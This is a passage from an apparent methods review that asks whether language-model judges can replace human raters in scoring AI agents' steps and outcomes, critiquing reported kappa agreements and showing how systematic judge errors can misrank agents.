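The models that Fan and colleagues tested also had difficulty judging usefulness. The two they examined in detail recognised neutral steps less reliably than good or bad ones, and often labelled them +1. Fan and colleagues point out that a step's value may become clear only later, for example if the agent uses a page it found ten steps earlier. A judge who sees the whole run can take this into account, but is then no longer judging the step from its context. The model judges are instructed not to use such hindsight, though it is hard to ignore the end of a run after reading it.

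Evidence that people agree least on usefulness is limited. In Wang and colleagues' study, progress came second to feasibility, and the overall agreement Fan and colleagues reported doesn't show how well people recognised neutral steps.

### Replacing raters with a model

Several of these studies compare model judges with people and conclude that a model can do the rating. Rosset and colleagues report that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Its kappa with human labels was 0.58 for outcome and 0.43 for process, compared with 0.57 and 0.45 between people.

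The outcome result is less convincing than it looks. Raters first judged each run on their own, then could change their judgement after seeing the model's verdict and reasoning. Their kappa with the model rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The 0.58 probably comes from the later judgements, because in that comparison the model rejected 31% of the runs that people had approved, compared with 62% in the first round and 35% in the second. If so, the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other only after they had read its reasons.

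Raters changed 34 verdicts on outcome, 31 of them from success to failure. Many of these changes may have been right. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly and a rater approved the run, but the model identified a cheaper car in the same list of results. Such corrections probably improved the human labels, but the labels were no longer independent of the model they were supposed to test.

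People disagreed about the outcome of 22 runs in the first round and 18 in the second, yet kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The prevalence problem probably explains the drop in kappa, since fewer runs counted as successes in the second round.

Wu and colleagues had three experts score 50 turns. Kappa was 0.874 between the experts and 0.851 between the model and the experts' average, so they conclude that the model performs about as well as an individual expert. But an average is easier to agree with than one person's scores because it is less noisy. If we treat kappa as a correlation, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three such experts a reliability of about 0.95. A fourth, equally reliable expert would then agree with that average at √(0.874 × 0.95) ≈ 0.91. The model still did well, but was probably a little worse than another expert, though the difference is uncertain with only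 50 turns.

A model can also match people's overall level of agreement while making a different kind of mistake. It tends to repeat its errors, so more labels won't average them out. Suppose a model labels every neutral step as useful:

| | Useful steps | Neutral steps | Bad steps | Useful, according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Agent B | 55% | 30% | 15% | 85% |

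The model is right about 90% of A's steps and 70% of B's, but it puts the agents in the wrong order.

A model's agreement with people therefore supports replacing them only on the question tested, and on similar runs. In Wang and colleagues' study, the best model came close to human agreement on whether a step completed a subgoal, so it could reasonably replace people on that question for similar tasks. It was far from human agreement on feasibility and progress. Averaging over whole tasks hides this weakness, because the model's estimates of the share of subgoals completed were then nearly as accurate as people's (93.0 against 96.0 out of 100).

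Agreement between several models is weaker evidence still. Pham and colleagues had three models label a much larger set of reasoning chains, and all three labels matched on 79.2% of steps. They used chains with high agreement as training data and gave the disputed ones to people. This focuses human effort on the hard cases, but nobody checks the chains on which the models largely agree. Two of the three models are also from the Qwen family and may make the same mistakes. If people labelled even a few hundred steps from the unchecked chains, they could estimate how often all three models are wrong together on those chains.
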